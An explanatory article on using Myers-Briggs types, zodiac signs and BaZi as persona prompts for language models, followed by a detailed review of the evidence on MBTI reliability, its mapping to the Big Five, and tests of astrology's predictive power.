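# Myers-Briggs types and star signs as prompts for language models

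## What are personality types, star signs and persona prompts?

A persona prompt tells a language model what role or personality to adopt before it does a task, for example "You are a patient maths teacher." Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can write in character on request. Many people take the character from a typology, a scheme that sorts people into a fixed set of categories. Two popular typologies are the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, which have codes like INTJ and ISFP, and the twelve signs of the zodiac. Someone might type "you are an INTJ" and expect cool, strategic answers, or "you are a Scorpio" and expect intense, secretive ones.

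Psychologists have serious doubts about the Myers-Briggs types, and star signs have no scientific support, but developers and researchers use both to create characters for language models.

### The Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a questionnaire that gives each person one of sixteen four-letter types. Each letter stands for one side of an either-or choice, called a dichotomy. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Myers-Briggs® Overview* calls the two sides "preferences" because, in its view, everybody uses both but leans towards one from birth.

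| Dichotomy | What it concerns | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| E/I | Where a person's energy goes and comes from | Extraversion: people and activity | Introversion: reflection and time alone |
| S/N | Taking in information | Sensing: concrete facts, the present | Intuition: patterns and possibilities |
| T/F | Making decisions | Thinking: logic and objective criteria | Feeling: values and the effect on people |
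| J/P | Dealing with the outside world | Judging: plans, order, settled questions | Perceiving: flexibility, open options |

Intuition gets the letter N because introversion already has the I. "Judging" doesn't mean being judgmental. With two options for each of the four letters, there are 16 types. An ISFP, for instance, prefers introversion, sensing, feeling and perceiving, which suggests somebody quiet and practical who decides by personal values and keeps plans flexible.

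The Myers-Briggs scheme began as a family project. Katharine Cook Briggs, an American with no formal training in psychology, began studying personality in 1917, after she met her future son-in-law and noticed how different his character was from the rest of the family's. She read biographies and worked out four temperaments, which she called meditative, spontaneous, executive and social. In 1921 the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung published *Psychological Types*. When the English translation came out in 1923, Briggs found that its theory resembled hers but went much further. Jung proposed four mental functions (sensation, intuition, thinking and feeling), each of which a person could direct inward or outward.

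Briggs and her daughter, Isabel Briggs Myers, added the J/P dichotomy and turned the theory into a questionnaire during the Second World War. They hoped it would help women entering industrial work for the first time to find jobs that suited them. The head of personnel at a large Philadelphia bank taught Myers how to construct a test. The first handbook appeared in 1944. The first official manual followed in 1962, backed by the Educational Testing Service, a private assessment organisation.

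Myers cared more about the direction of a preference than its strength, so someone who leans very slightly towards introversion gets the same I as someone who strongly prefers it. The foundation also insists that the instrument sorts preferences and does not measure traits, ability, skill or character, and that people can act against their type when a situation calls for it. People who write persona prompts mostly ignore this. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that some types are better than others at certain tasks, for example that an ISFJ will give better emotional support than an INTJ. Prompting a model this way may or may not work, but the foundation disclaims this use of the types.

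### The test most people mean, and the Big Five

Many people who know their four-letter Myers-Briggs type got it from a test other than the official MBTI. The MBTI is proprietary, and its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, does not offer it free online. The popular free test belongs to an unrelated company, 16Personalities, which says people have taken it more than 1.5 billion times. A common estimate is that 50 million people have taken the MBTI.

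The two tests share little beyond their letters. 16Personalities dropped Jung's mental functions, which it considers too hard to measure, and built its scales by reworking the Big Five. It reports each scale as a percentage and adds a fifth, "assertive" (A) or "turbulent" (T), so a result reads ISFP-A or ISFP-T. It also changed what some of the shared letters stand for, so S is "observant" and P is "prospecting". Each type has a nickname, such as "the Adventurer" for ISFP. In *Our Framework*, 16Personalities warns that five people who all call themselves INFJ may have five different definitions in mind.

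This mix-up also appears in research on language models. Besta and colleagues use what they call the official 16Personalities test to check whether characters assigned a personality type have taken it on, and they treat its scores as MBTI scores. Clearer Thinking, which publishes its own guide to such tests, points out that most studies of the framework in people use free or academic versions because the official one is so closely guarded. Any report that a person or model "tested as ISFP" therefore needs to include the name of the test.

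The Big Five is the standard research model of personality. It scores people on five continuous traits:

- openness, meaning curiosity and a taste for novelty
- conscientiousness, meaning self-discipline and organisation
- extraversion, meaning sociability and assertiveness
- agreeableness, meaning empathy, cooperation and trust
- neuroticism, meaning a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions

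The Big Five doesn't sort people into types. Someone who scores 55% on extraversion is near the middle, whereas a typology would group that person under E with someone who scores 95%. But five numbers are hard to remember and share, and they make a less catchy prompt than "you are an INTJ".

### Star signs and BaZi

A star sign is the zodiac sign that astrologers assign to a person based on the Sun's position at their birth. There are twelve, each covering about a month; Scorpio, for example, runs from roughly 23 October to 21 November. Astrologers traditionally group the signs under four elements (Scorpio is a water sign) and give each sign a typical personality. Full Western astrology also uses the positions of the Moon and planets. The Sun-only version is a modern simplification that newspaper horoscopes made popular in England in the 1930s.

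BaZi, or the Four Pillars of Destiny, is a Chinese system based on the year, month, day and hour of birth. Each of these four "pillars" consists of two characters, one of the ten Heavenly Stems and one of the twelve Earthly Branches, and *bazi* means "eight characters". Each character is linked to wood, fire, earth, metal or water. The stem of the day stands for the person, and the practitioner reads personality and fortune from how the other characters support or oppose it. Ten-year and one-year cycles are supposed to show how the person's luck changes over a lifetime.

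Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BaZi-Based Character Simulation Benchmark*, built a system that uses BaZi to write personas, intended for games and storytelling. It takes a date, time and place of birth and a gender. A rule-based program computes the eight characters, and further steps interpret them by the traditional rules and work out what they imply for health, career, wealth, relationships and family. The system produces a long persona prompt, which can differ from one year of the character's life to the next. Zheng and colleagues present BaZi as a way to generate detailed characters and disavow any metaphysical claim.

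A Myers-Briggs type summarises a person's answers to a questionnaire, so even a crude version of it includes something the person reported, whereas a star sign depends on their date of birth.

### Reliability, validity and self-report

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when someone repeats it, and validity is how well it measures what it claims to measure and predicts what it should. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a person's star sign is almost perfectly reliable because their date of birth doesn't change, but that isn't evidence that Scorpios are secretive.

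The usual way to check reliability is to give the same people the same test twice and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. The textbook chapter *Psychological Measurement* sets the threshold for good reliability at 0.80. 16Personalities reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.83 for its five scales, from 2,900 people who retook the test after five to seven months. The company uses a lower threshold of 0.70. The weaker scales fall slightly short of the textbook's threshold, though people do change over a gap that long. These correlations are for the percentage scores. The type letters are less stable, because someone who moves from 52% introverted to 48% gets a new type despite barely changing.

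Validity is harder to establish. It depends on how a score is used, so a test can fail at one job and still be useful for another. *Reliability and Validity* (2018), another textbook chapter, gives the example of a "loud voice" test of extroversion, which it says would probably do badly at picking good telemarketers. 16Personalities also cites a 91.2% accuracy rating from people who took its test, but that figure counts those who felt the description fitted them, and a vague or flattering description could earn a high rating too.

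All these questionnaires rely on self-report, meaning what a person or a model says about itself rather than what it does. Someone may tick "I enjoy parties" but leave every party early. Similarly, a model prompted to be an introvert might tick all the introvert's boxes but write as chattily as before, and a questionnaire alone would not reveal the difference.

### How a chat model takes in a persona prompt

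A chat model writes its reply one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and picks one. The model receives the conversation as a single document, with any instructions from the developer at the top, followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies in order. A persona prompt is a sentence or a few paragraphs in that document, usually near the top.

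Call the persona prompt *s*, the user's message *u*, and the pieces of the reply *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The model draws piece number *t* from the distribution

P(*y*ₜ | *s*, *u*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The persona *s* stays to the right of the bar for every piece of the reply. If a user swaps INTJ for ISFP in *s*, every one of these distributions can shift. Many will barely move (the word after "the capital of France is" will be "Paris" for either type), while others may move a lot, such as the choice between "I think" and "I feel". The model's earlier words are to the right of the bar as well. Once a reply has opened in a shy tone, the opening itself makes a shy second sentence more likely.

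A persona prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In a new chat without the prompt, the model returns to its default persona, the character it shows when nobody has asked for another.

A prompt can tell a model to be a Scorpio or tell it that the user is one. Cheng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents*, call the first role-playing and the second personalization. In role-playing the model acts as the character, and in personalization it adapts its answers to the user's character. Most of the research on types and signs as prompts concerns role-playing.

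### One type, three prompts

Besta and colleagues tried three styles of prompt for giving a model a type. The bare label in the table below is their wording, but the two trait descriptions are short illustrations of styles that run much longer in their work.

| Form | The ISFP as a prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare label | "Respond from an ISFP perspective." |
| Trait description that names the theory | "Answer as a person with the Myers-Briggs type ISFP. In Myers-Briggs theory this means that you prefer introversion, sensing, feeling and perceiving: you recharge alone, trust concrete facts, decide by your values and keep your options open." |
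| Trait description that never names the type | "You are quiet and warm. You notice how things look and sound, you care how a decision will affect people, and you would rather improvise than follow a schedule." |

A prompt tests the type label itself only if it gives the label alone. The four letters "ISFP" contain no instructions, so the model's response to them has to come from what it learned about ISFPs in training. If the prompt instead describes the type without naming it, and the model writes quietly and warmly, it is following ordinary English adjectives and would do the same if the Myers-Briggs typology didn't exist. If a prompt contains both the letters and the description, we can't tell which of them caused the behavior. The same applies to star signs, so "you are a Scorpio" and "you are intense and secretive" are different experiments.

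The forms are surprisingly hard to keep separate in practice. The supposedly unnamed ISFP description that Besta and colleagues used covers communication, leadership, stress and other topics in several hundred words. But it opens with the type's 16Personalities nickname, "the Adventurer", and lists all four preferences. Their ENTJ text likewise opens with "the Commander". A model trained on text about personality types could recover the code from either description. The ESTJ text describes a practical, outspoken organiser without any such giveaway, so the sixteen descriptions are not equally anonymous.

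The printed sample of a prompt that does name the type has a different flaw, which is that it has INFJ in its heading but INTJ in its instruction. It then gives the model four worked answers to imitate, one per dichotomy, and these come from an introverted, intuitive, *feeling* and judging character, an INFJ. This may be just a slip in the printed version. Still, a deliberate mismatch of this sort would make a good experiment, because it would show whether a model follows the letters or the examples.

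### Who uses typed characters

One use is in teams of AI agents, which are models set up to work through a task in steps and pass messages to each other. Besta and colleagues give each agent a Myers-Briggs type and let the group reach a decision in one of three ways. In the simplest, every agent answers alone and the majority answer wins. In the second, agents take turns writing to a shared "blackboard", each choosing who goes next, until they agree and a separate judge agent records the decision. The third adds a private scratchpad where each agent notes its own view before the discussion starts, so that it doesn't rely only on the other agents' opinions. The hope is that agents with different personality types will be less likely to make the same mistakes.

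Cheng and colleagues used single Myers-Briggs letters, rather than whole types, to build simulated customers for testing an automated salesperson. For each of the eight letters, they gave ChatGPT a list of typical traits (an extravert will "act before thinking it through", for instance) and had it invent ten people. One of the extraverts is Mia Gomez, a 27-year-old event planner who loves meeting people and dancing at local clubs. Her profile never mentions a type. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, then played each of the 80 customers in five conversations. The salesperson, a version of the same model with extra training, succeeded most often with the extraverts (82.7%) and least often with the judging customers (62.1%). No real shoppers took part, so the gap only shows how one model plays these characters. Each character also had a job, an age and hobbies, so personality may not fully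 explain the gap.

Star signs are used in companion chatbots. One project on Manus Academy, a site connected with the AI agent Manus, offers 24 characters based on the twelve signs, for conversation and emotional support. The software builds a layered memory for the characters by condensing each dialogue into fragments and then into a diary, and their personas change as the chats go on. Users can rehearse a talk with a partner of a given sign, or find out which signs are supposed to suit them. A "Reset Digital Life" button lets them manage what the characters remember.

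## Do the Myers-Briggs types describe people accurately?

The Myers-Briggs types describe people only roughly. The questions behind the four letters measure real differences between people, but the sixteen types record them poorly. Critics and defenders of the MBTI often conflate three claims: that people fall into distinct types, that a person keeps the same type over time, and that type predicts what the person will do. One can be true without the others. Adult height, for example, stays much the same from year to year and predicts who can reach the top shelf, but people don't fall into two distinct types, tall and short.

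### Do people fall into distinct types?

If introverts and extraverts were separate kinds of people, you would expect a graph of everyone's E/I scores to have two humps. A trait that varies by degree usually produces one hump, with most people near the middle.

Researchers were looking for two humps in MBTI scores before the test had an official manual. In *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, Lord (1958) noted that scores in some groups seemed to have two or more humps, and devised a significance test for whether chance could have produced them. Later studies mostly found a single hump, though it was sometimes flatter than a bell curve.

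The best-known assessment is McCrae and Costa's (1989) *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, which compared the MBTI results of 468 adults, aged 19 to 93, with Big Five ratings by the same people and by their peers. It found no support for either-or preferences or distinct types, and concluded that the MBTI measured four fairly independent dimensions. McCrae and Costa favoured the Big Five and had written the Big Five questionnaire they used, so they weren't neutral, but a more recent study points the same way. For *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) wrote their own MBTI-style questionnaire for the website Clearer Thinking, because the official one is proprietary. Every trait they measured had a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

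A single hump doesn't quite rule out types. Men and women differ in average height, but a graph of all adults' heights has one hump because the two groups overlap so much. Two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Introverts and extraverts could in principle be two heavily overlapping groups, but then many people would score close to the dividing line, and a questionnaire would often misclassify them.

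The Myers-Briggs Company replies that a preference is like handedness, since a person can use both hands and still be right-handed. But when people are asked which hand they use to write, throw and brush their teeth, most lean heavily to the right, a smaller group leans to the left, and few land in the middle. E/I scores don't split into two groups this way. The company also compares the MBTI to a pregnancy test, which sorts people and doesn't measure them. Unlike a pregnancy test, though, the official MBTI results grade each preference as slight, moderate, clear or very clear.

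The company also argues that the either-or pairs can't be artificial because they correlate with scales on other personality tests, including the Big Five. Those correlations are good evidence that the E/I scale measures something, but not that there is a boundary in the middle of it, since a purely continuous trait would correlate with other tests just as well. The scoring method doesn't show a boundary either. The current version, released in 2018, uses latent class analysis, which assigns people to hidden groups based on their answers. When set to find two groups, this method will produce two even if the trait follows a smooth bell curve.

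### Do people keep the same type?

The scores behind the letters are fairly reliable. The company's figures below are for Form M, the standard version of the questionnaire from 1998, and Global Step I, which replaced it in 2018.

| Version and gap between tests | Correlation for each scale | Same four letters | At least three letters the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form M, about a month | 0.94–0.97 | 65% | 93% |
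| Form M, up to four years | 0.57–0.81 | not given | not given |
| Global Step I, up to 15 weeks | 0.81–0.86 | just over half | 90% |

Much of the MBTI's bad reputation comes from the psychologist David Pittenger's 1993 claim that half of the people who retake it after five weeks get a different letter on at least one scale. The Myers-Briggs Company traced this figure to a 1979 study of a version it has since replaced at least twice, and complains that critics should use data on the current one. That is a fair request, but the current figure is hardly better. The company reports that just over half of the people who retook Global Step I got the same four letters, so nearly half changed at least one.

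How can reliable scales produce such unreliable types? Suppose that each letter has an 85% chance of staying the same, and that the four letters change independently. The chance of keeping all four is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

or 52%. The chance of changing exactly one letter is 4 × 0.85³ × 0.15, about 37%, so 89% of people would keep at least three. These are almost exactly the figures for Global Step I.

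The scales are only approximately independent. Ross and Stricker (1962), in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales*, found that the E/I, S/N and T/F scales were independent in high school and college samples. In Ferretti and colleagues' data, however, people who scored high on sensing also tended to score high on judging. If someone is near the middle on both scales, both letters may change together, which would leave slightly more whole types unchanged than the multiplication implies.

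It's also possible to work out how often a letter should change from the retest correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and the dividing line is in the middle, a scale with a retest correlation of *r* gives the same letter twice with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

For *r* = 0.95, which is about as reliable as personality scales ever get, each letter stays the same 90% of the time, and all four stay the same only 65% of the time, which matches the Form M figure. About a third of people would therefore get a new type within a month even on a test this reliable. For *r* = 0.83, each letter stays the same 81% of the time and the whole type 43% of the time. Global Step I does a little better than this, perhaps because its letters divide people unevenly, which leaves fewer people near the dividing line.

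The company replies that random letters would match on all four only 6.25% of the time, so the MBTI does eight times better than chance. That shows the results aren't random, but people who describe themselves by their type presumably expect more than that. The company's better point is that nobody holds the Big Five to this standard by asking how often all five scores stay in the same category. If psychologists cut the Big Five scales in half and gave people five-letter codes, those codes would change even more often than MBTI types, because five letters that each stay the same 85% of the time would all match only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But the Big Five doesn't use codes. The problem comes from the letters, and the company could avoid most of it by reporting the scores.

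According to the company, when people change one letter, it is usually the one on which their preference was least clear, and clear preferences rarely flip. So a type code mixes reliable letters with near coin-tosses, and a reader can't tell which are which from the code alone. The official procedure includes a "best-fit" step that is meant to address this. People read the type descriptions, discuss them with a certified practitioner or work through an online equivalent, and decide for themselves which type suits them. This may well produce a steadier answer than the questionnaire alone, but it also makes the final type partly a matter of which description a person likes. People who take a free test online skip this step.

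Outside the company's manuals, there is less evidence on the MBTI's accuracy than its fame would suggest. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Capraro and Capraro, who pooled reliability figures from earlier studies. Reliability was generally between 0.80 and 0.87, but on the T/F scale it fell as low as 0.64 in some samples. The newest review, *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers 193 studies that used Form M between 1999 and 2024, with 57,170 participants in total. Internal consistency, which is how well the questions on a scale agree with each other, was good at 0.845 to 0.921. But only ten of the studies offered evidence on it, while 178 reported the proportion of participants with each type. Erford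 and colleagues found no retest studies outside the manual, though the foundation says in its summary of the review that they missed several from the early 2000s.

### How the letters map onto the Big Five

McCrae and Costa found that the MBTI's four scales measure aspects of four of the Big Five traits. They suggested interpreting MBTI results in terms of those traits and dropping Jung's theory. In a 2016 white paper for the MBTI's publisher, J. J. Arneson pooled their correlations with those from similar studies. The Myers-Briggs Company reports the results, which cover 2,243 people. A positive correlation means that a higher score on the trait goes with the second letter of the pair, and a negative correlation means that it goes with the first.

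| MBTI scale | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E/I | **−0.79** | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| S/N | 0.06 | **0.65** | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| T/F | 0.14 | 0.10 | **0.42** | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| J/P | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.01 | **−0.53** | 0.09 |

E is close to Big Five extraversion, N resembles openness, F goes with agreeableness and J with conscientiousness, but the match is much better for some letters than for others. E/I and extraversion share 62% of their variation (the square of their correlation), while T/F and agreeableness share only 18%. Thinking types are somewhat less agreeable than feeling types on average, but plenty are very agreeable.

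Arneson also corrected the correlations for unreliability, so they estimate what perfectly reliable questionnaires would show. If two questionnaires each had a reliability of 0.85, for example, the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.67 to 0.79. People's actual scores are therefore less strongly correlated than the table suggests.

J/P is the hardest of the four scales to translate into Big Five traits. McCrae and Costa questioned its standard interpretation in 1989. On the questionnaire by Ferretti and colleagues, people who scored toward judging tended to be more conscientious, but also less extraverted and less open. Together, these three traits predicted J/P scores with an R of only 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. The questionnaire's J/P scale evidently also measures something else, though this may not be quite what the official scale measures.

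None of the four letters stands for neuroticism. Introverts score a little higher on it, but two introverts with the same four letters can differ a lot in how much they worry. The company's explanation is that neuroticism had no place in Jung's theory or Myers's. Neuroticism is the least flattering of the Big Five, so leaving it out makes it possible to give everybody a pleasant description, but the descriptions then miss a good deal about how people's lives go. The assertive/turbulent scale on the 16Personalities test looks like an attempt to put neuroticism back.

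### What it costs to turn a scale into two boxes

Even where a letter matches a trait well, it contains less information than the score it came from, because it leaves out how far a person is from the middle of the scale.

There is a standard way to calculate the loss. Let *Z* be a person's score, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that scores follow a bell curve. Now replace the score with a letter *L*, which is +1 for everybody above the middle and −1 for everybody below it. *L* also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between the score and the letter is just the average of *Z* × *L*. Multiplying a negative score by −1 makes it positive, so *Z* × *L* is always the person's distance from the middle, |*Z*|. For a bell curve the average distance is

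√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If an outcome such as income rises steadily with the score and has a correlation of *r* with it, its correlation with the letter is 0.80*r*. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24, and the share of the outcome's variation that the measure accounts for falls by more than a third, from 9% to just under 6%. This loss occurs even if everyone answers the questions without mistakes.

The calculation assumes that outcomes don't jump at the midpoint of the scale. If introverts and extraverts were two kinds of people and outcomes did jump there, the letter could predict outcomes as well as the score does, or better. Comparing their predictions is therefore a way to test for distinct types without looking for two humps in the distribution of scores.

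### Does type predict what people do?

Ferretti and colleagues ran this comparison by giving 559 paid participants in the US a 60-question MBTI-style questionnaire, a 60-question Big Five questionnaire and a test for the Enneagram, a typology with nine numbered types. The participants also answered questions about their lives, from which the researchers took 37 outcomes, including life satisfaction, income, exercise, close friendships, criminal convictions and the number of times someone had lost a job. The researchers fitted a statistical model on nine-tenths of the people, predicted the outcomes of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predictions for everyone. This keeps a test with more scales from appearing more accurate just because it gives the model more numbers to fit.

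The accuracy measure, R, works much like a correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average for everyone.

| What the model knew about each person | Average R over 37 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores | 0.23 |
| Big Five scores without neuroticism | 0.18 |
| Four MBTI-style scores | 0.15 |
| Four MBTI-style letters | 0.11 |

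The letters predicted about half as well as the Big Five. Their R was 73% of the R for the scores they came from, slightly worse than the 80% that the bell-curve calculation gives. There is no sign that the midpoint is special. Adding the MBTI-style results to the Big Five didn't improve its predictions. The Enneagram predicted better than the letters but worse than the Big Five, and star signs predicted nothing.

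None of these tests predicts much about an individual. The Big Five accounted for about 6% of the variation in the average outcome, and the four letters for roughly 1%. Several of the outcomes are ratings of satisfaction or distress, which anxious people tend to answer more negatively, so the list may favour any test that includes neuroticism. Without neuroticism, the Big Five's lead over the MBTI-style scores shrinks to 0.18 against 0.15, a difference that Ferretti and colleagues say could be due to chance. On this evidence, the four dimensions behind the MBTI are respectable, and the test predicts less well than the Big Five mostly because it leaves out neuroticism and reduces scores to letters.

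The researchers published an indignant letter they had received from the Myers-Briggs Company. The company's main objection was that they had tested their own questionnaire, not the MBTI. This is true, and the official questionnaire might do better. The researchers had checked theirs against 118 people who already knew their type, and it matched 72% of the individual letters but the whole type for only 32% of people. Some of those people had probably misremembered their type or got it from a poor test. The researchers offered to repeat the comparison if the company gave them the official test for free. But better questions wouldn't recover the accuracy lost by using letters or add the missing trait. The company also says that other research has found the MBTI to add something to the Big Five. Its website lists a few such studies, including some on trust and on how people explain events. It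 also cites a 2008 study by Furnham, Jensen and Crump in which the Big Five improved on the MBTI's predictions of performance.

The Myers-Briggs Company agrees with its critics that there is no evidence that some types do better than others in a given occupation. Type is somewhat related to which occupation people choose, and people whose type is rare in their occupation seem somewhat more likely to want to leave it. The link with overall job satisfaction is unclear.

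The company's most interesting evidence on behaviour comes from a 2018 conference paper by Anderson, Kulas and Thompson. They asked 160 students, ten for each of the sixteen types, to rate an imaginary manager of that type on a standard list of management behaviours. They then compared the students' ratings with other people's ratings of 4,450 real managers whose types were known. The students' picture of a type resembled the average real manager of that type, and it resembled managers of other types less as they shared fewer letters with it. So the stereotypes contain some truth about averages. However, two types can have clearly different averages while most of their members overlap, so the result doesn't tell an employer how a particular ENTJ will behave.

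Defenders also point out that people recognise themselves in their type. In a 2013 study by Schaubhut, which the company also cites, 1,886 people rated several type descriptions, and for all sixteen types the matching description got the highest average rating. The differences were large for five types, medium for nine, and small for INTJ and INFJ. This answers the objection that the descriptions, like horoscopes, are so vague and flattering that anyone would accept any of them (psychologists call this the Barnum effect). But the descriptions were matched to people's own answers, and someone who reports that they like making plans will probably agree with a description that calls them a planner.

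Another defence, which is harder to test, relies on the word "preference". The Psychologist's *In defence of the MBTI* (2015) answers a critic who had typed as a feeling person but sometimes enjoyed conflict and debate. It defines a preference as what feels most natural and comfortable, so someone can enjoy arguing and still prefer feeling. The company likewise says that an inspirational public speaker may really be an introvert who is using extraversion to do the job. This is reasonable up to a point, since introverts in the Big Five aren't expected to be quiet all the time either. But if a defender can explain any behaviour against type as a departure from preference, no behaviour could show that the type was wrong. Defenders who use this argument can't also present the behaviour of 4,450 managers as evidence for the types.

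### Is it fair to judge the MBTI by its predictions?

The publisher's main defence is that the MBTI was never meant to predict behaviour. It sells the test for coaching, team building and self-understanding, and says that nobody should use it to hire people or assign them to roles. It objects to these uses on ethical grounds, and also because a job applicant could easily fake whichever type the employer seemed to want, since the purpose of each question is obvious and the test has no scale for detecting lies.

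Moyle and Hackston, in *It’s Not Just a Matter of Opinion*, develop this into a general argument. They say that academics judge personality tests by standards designed for selecting staff, and that a test for personal development needs different ones, such as simplicity and a positive tone. They propose "experiential validity", which is the extent to which a test achieves the result its user wanted, and they call for more research on it. Both have ties to the publisher. John Hackston works for The Myers-Briggs Company, and Penny Moyle used to run its European distributor. (They also give their own types in the byline, ENTJ and INTP.)

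This is a good answer to the complaint about job performance, because the test's makers tell people not to use it for that. It's a weaker answer to the complaint about changing types, because someone who reflects for a month on being an introvert and then retests as an extravert has reason to wonder what they were reflecting on. It doesn't answer the evidence against distinct types, because whether people have one of two preferences doesn't depend on how they use the test. A coach could have the same conversation using scores instead of types, and could then tell a client that they're near the middle.

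The evidence for experiential validity comes largely from people saying they were satisfied with the test. The Myers-Briggs Company reports a survey of 944 US adults in which 82% of those who remembered taking the MBTI called it at least moderately useful. In another sample of about 1,500 people who had received a proper interpretation of their results, 96% said they would recommend it. Neither figure shows whether people would have been just as satisfied with a different test, or with an hour of talking about their personality without a test.

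Ferretti and colleagues compared people's reactions to different tests by giving 236 people reports on their MBTI-style type, Big Five traits and Enneagram type in random order. 10% disagreed that the MBTI-style report made them feel good about their personality, compared with 19% for the Big Five report. The wording probably matters, since being a "thinking" type sounds nicer than being low in agreeableness. In a follow-up with 241 people in November 2024, the MBTI-style report also had the highest average accuracy rating, just ahead of the Big Five report.

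In *Why not take a more balanced perspective?*, Moyle seems to accept the difference between a test that people find useful and one that measures them well. She recalls being inclined to side with the sceptics as a doctoral student at Oxford, because many other measures were more accurate and suited her research better. Her view of the MBTI changed after she moved into business psychology and training.

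## Do star signs say anything about character?

You can learn almost nothing about a person's character from their star sign. People with different signs get nearly identical scores on personality questionnaires, and astrologers who work from full birth charts do about as well as someone guessing. Even so, almost a third of US adults in a YouGov poll agreed at least somewhat that Sun-sign astrology is accurate (cited in Clearer Thinking, *Can astrological sun signs (or zodiac signs) predict facts about people's lives?*, 2024).

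### What can you predict from a star sign?

The largest comparison comes from William Chopik, a psychologist at Michigan State University, who posted it on the social network Bluesky in 2025. It covers the Big Five scores of 324,929 people. Star sign explained less than 0.1% of the variance in personality, and the twelve signs look the same on his bar charts.

Variance measures how much people differ from each other. If star signs explained 100% of the variance in extraversion, all Scorpios would be equally extraverted and you could work out a person's score from their birthday, while if they explained 0%, every sign would have the same average score.

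To see what 0.1% is worth, suppose you have to guess a stranger's extraversion on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. If you know nothing about the stranger, your best guess is 50, and your typical error is 10 points. If you know the sign, you can guess the average for that sign instead, and your typical error becomes

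10 × √(1 − 0.001) ≈ 9.995

which is an improvement of five-thousandths of a point. Or suppose you only have to say whether the stranger is more or less extraverted than average. Tossing a coin would get 50 people in 100 right, and knowing their signs would get you about 51.

In a sample this large, even a difference too small to be useful can be statistically significant, so the headline "star sign is significantly related to personality" could be true. Birthdays might also matter a little for ordinary reasons. Zheng and colleagues cite research linking month of birth to some health risks, and children's age when they start school to their results. But the school-age effect depends on the school's cut-off date, not the zodiac, so a country with a different cut-off would favour different signs.

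Clearer Thinking recorded the star signs of 308 people in the US and used them to try to predict 37 outcomes in their lives, as in its comparison of personality tests. The signs predicted none of the outcomes better than guessing the average, while the same people's Big Five scores predicted 22 of them to some degree. When the team repeated the analysis with randomly assigned signs, by chance one outcome appeared predictable.

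With 308 people, there are only about 26 per sign, and Clearer Thinking says its method would miss a small effect, such as Pisces being 3% more likely to have deep emotional connections. Chopik's sample is big enough to find effects that small, but the data only cover personality scores.

### Can astrologers do better with a full birth chart?

Several astrologers complained that Clearer Thinking had tested tabloid astrology. Most professionals use a natal chart, which shows the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets at the time and place of a person's birth.

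The physicist Shawn Carlson ran the best-known test of natal charts. He described it in a 1983 preprint, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, and *Nature* published it in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*. Astrologers from the National Council for Geocosmic Research, a respected astrological organisation, helped design the experiment and approved it as fair. Twenty-eight astrologers agreed to take part, though some later dropped out.

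For each chart, an astrologer received three personality profiles, one belonging to the chart's owner and two to people chosen at random. The profiles came from the California Personality Inventory (CPI), a questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items and 18 scales, which the advisers had picked as the closest match to what a chart reveals. The test was double-blind, so neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew which code number belonged to which person. The astrologers ranked the three profiles by how well they fitted the chart. Guessing would put the right profile first a third of the time, and the advisers predicted that the astrologers would do so at least half the time.

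| Where the astrologers ranked the right profile | Number of charts | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 39 |
| Second | 46 | 38 |
| Third | 28 | 38 |

The astrologers' first choice was right for 34% of the 116 charts, 3.3 standard deviations below their advisers' prediction. The astrologers also rated how well each profile fit on a scale from 1 to 10, and Carlson found that first choices with high ratings were no more likely to be right. He concluded that the experiment "clearly refutes the astrological hypothesis".

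In the other half of the experiment, 83 volunteers tried to pick their own chart reading out of three, and 28 of them (34%) succeeded. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because the volunteers couldn't reliably recognise their own CPI profiles either. If people can't pick out an accurate description of themselves, they would fail this test even if astrology worked.

The psychologist Suitbert Ertel disputed the verdict on the astrologers in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009). He points out that Carlson had planned to count first and second choices together but never properly did so. Together they come to 86 hits, against about 77 expected from guessing. The probability of doing at least that well by luck is 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Ertel also read the 1-to-10 ratings off Carlson's graphs and analysed them all together.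 He found that higher-rated profiles were slightly more likely to be the right ones (p = 0.037).

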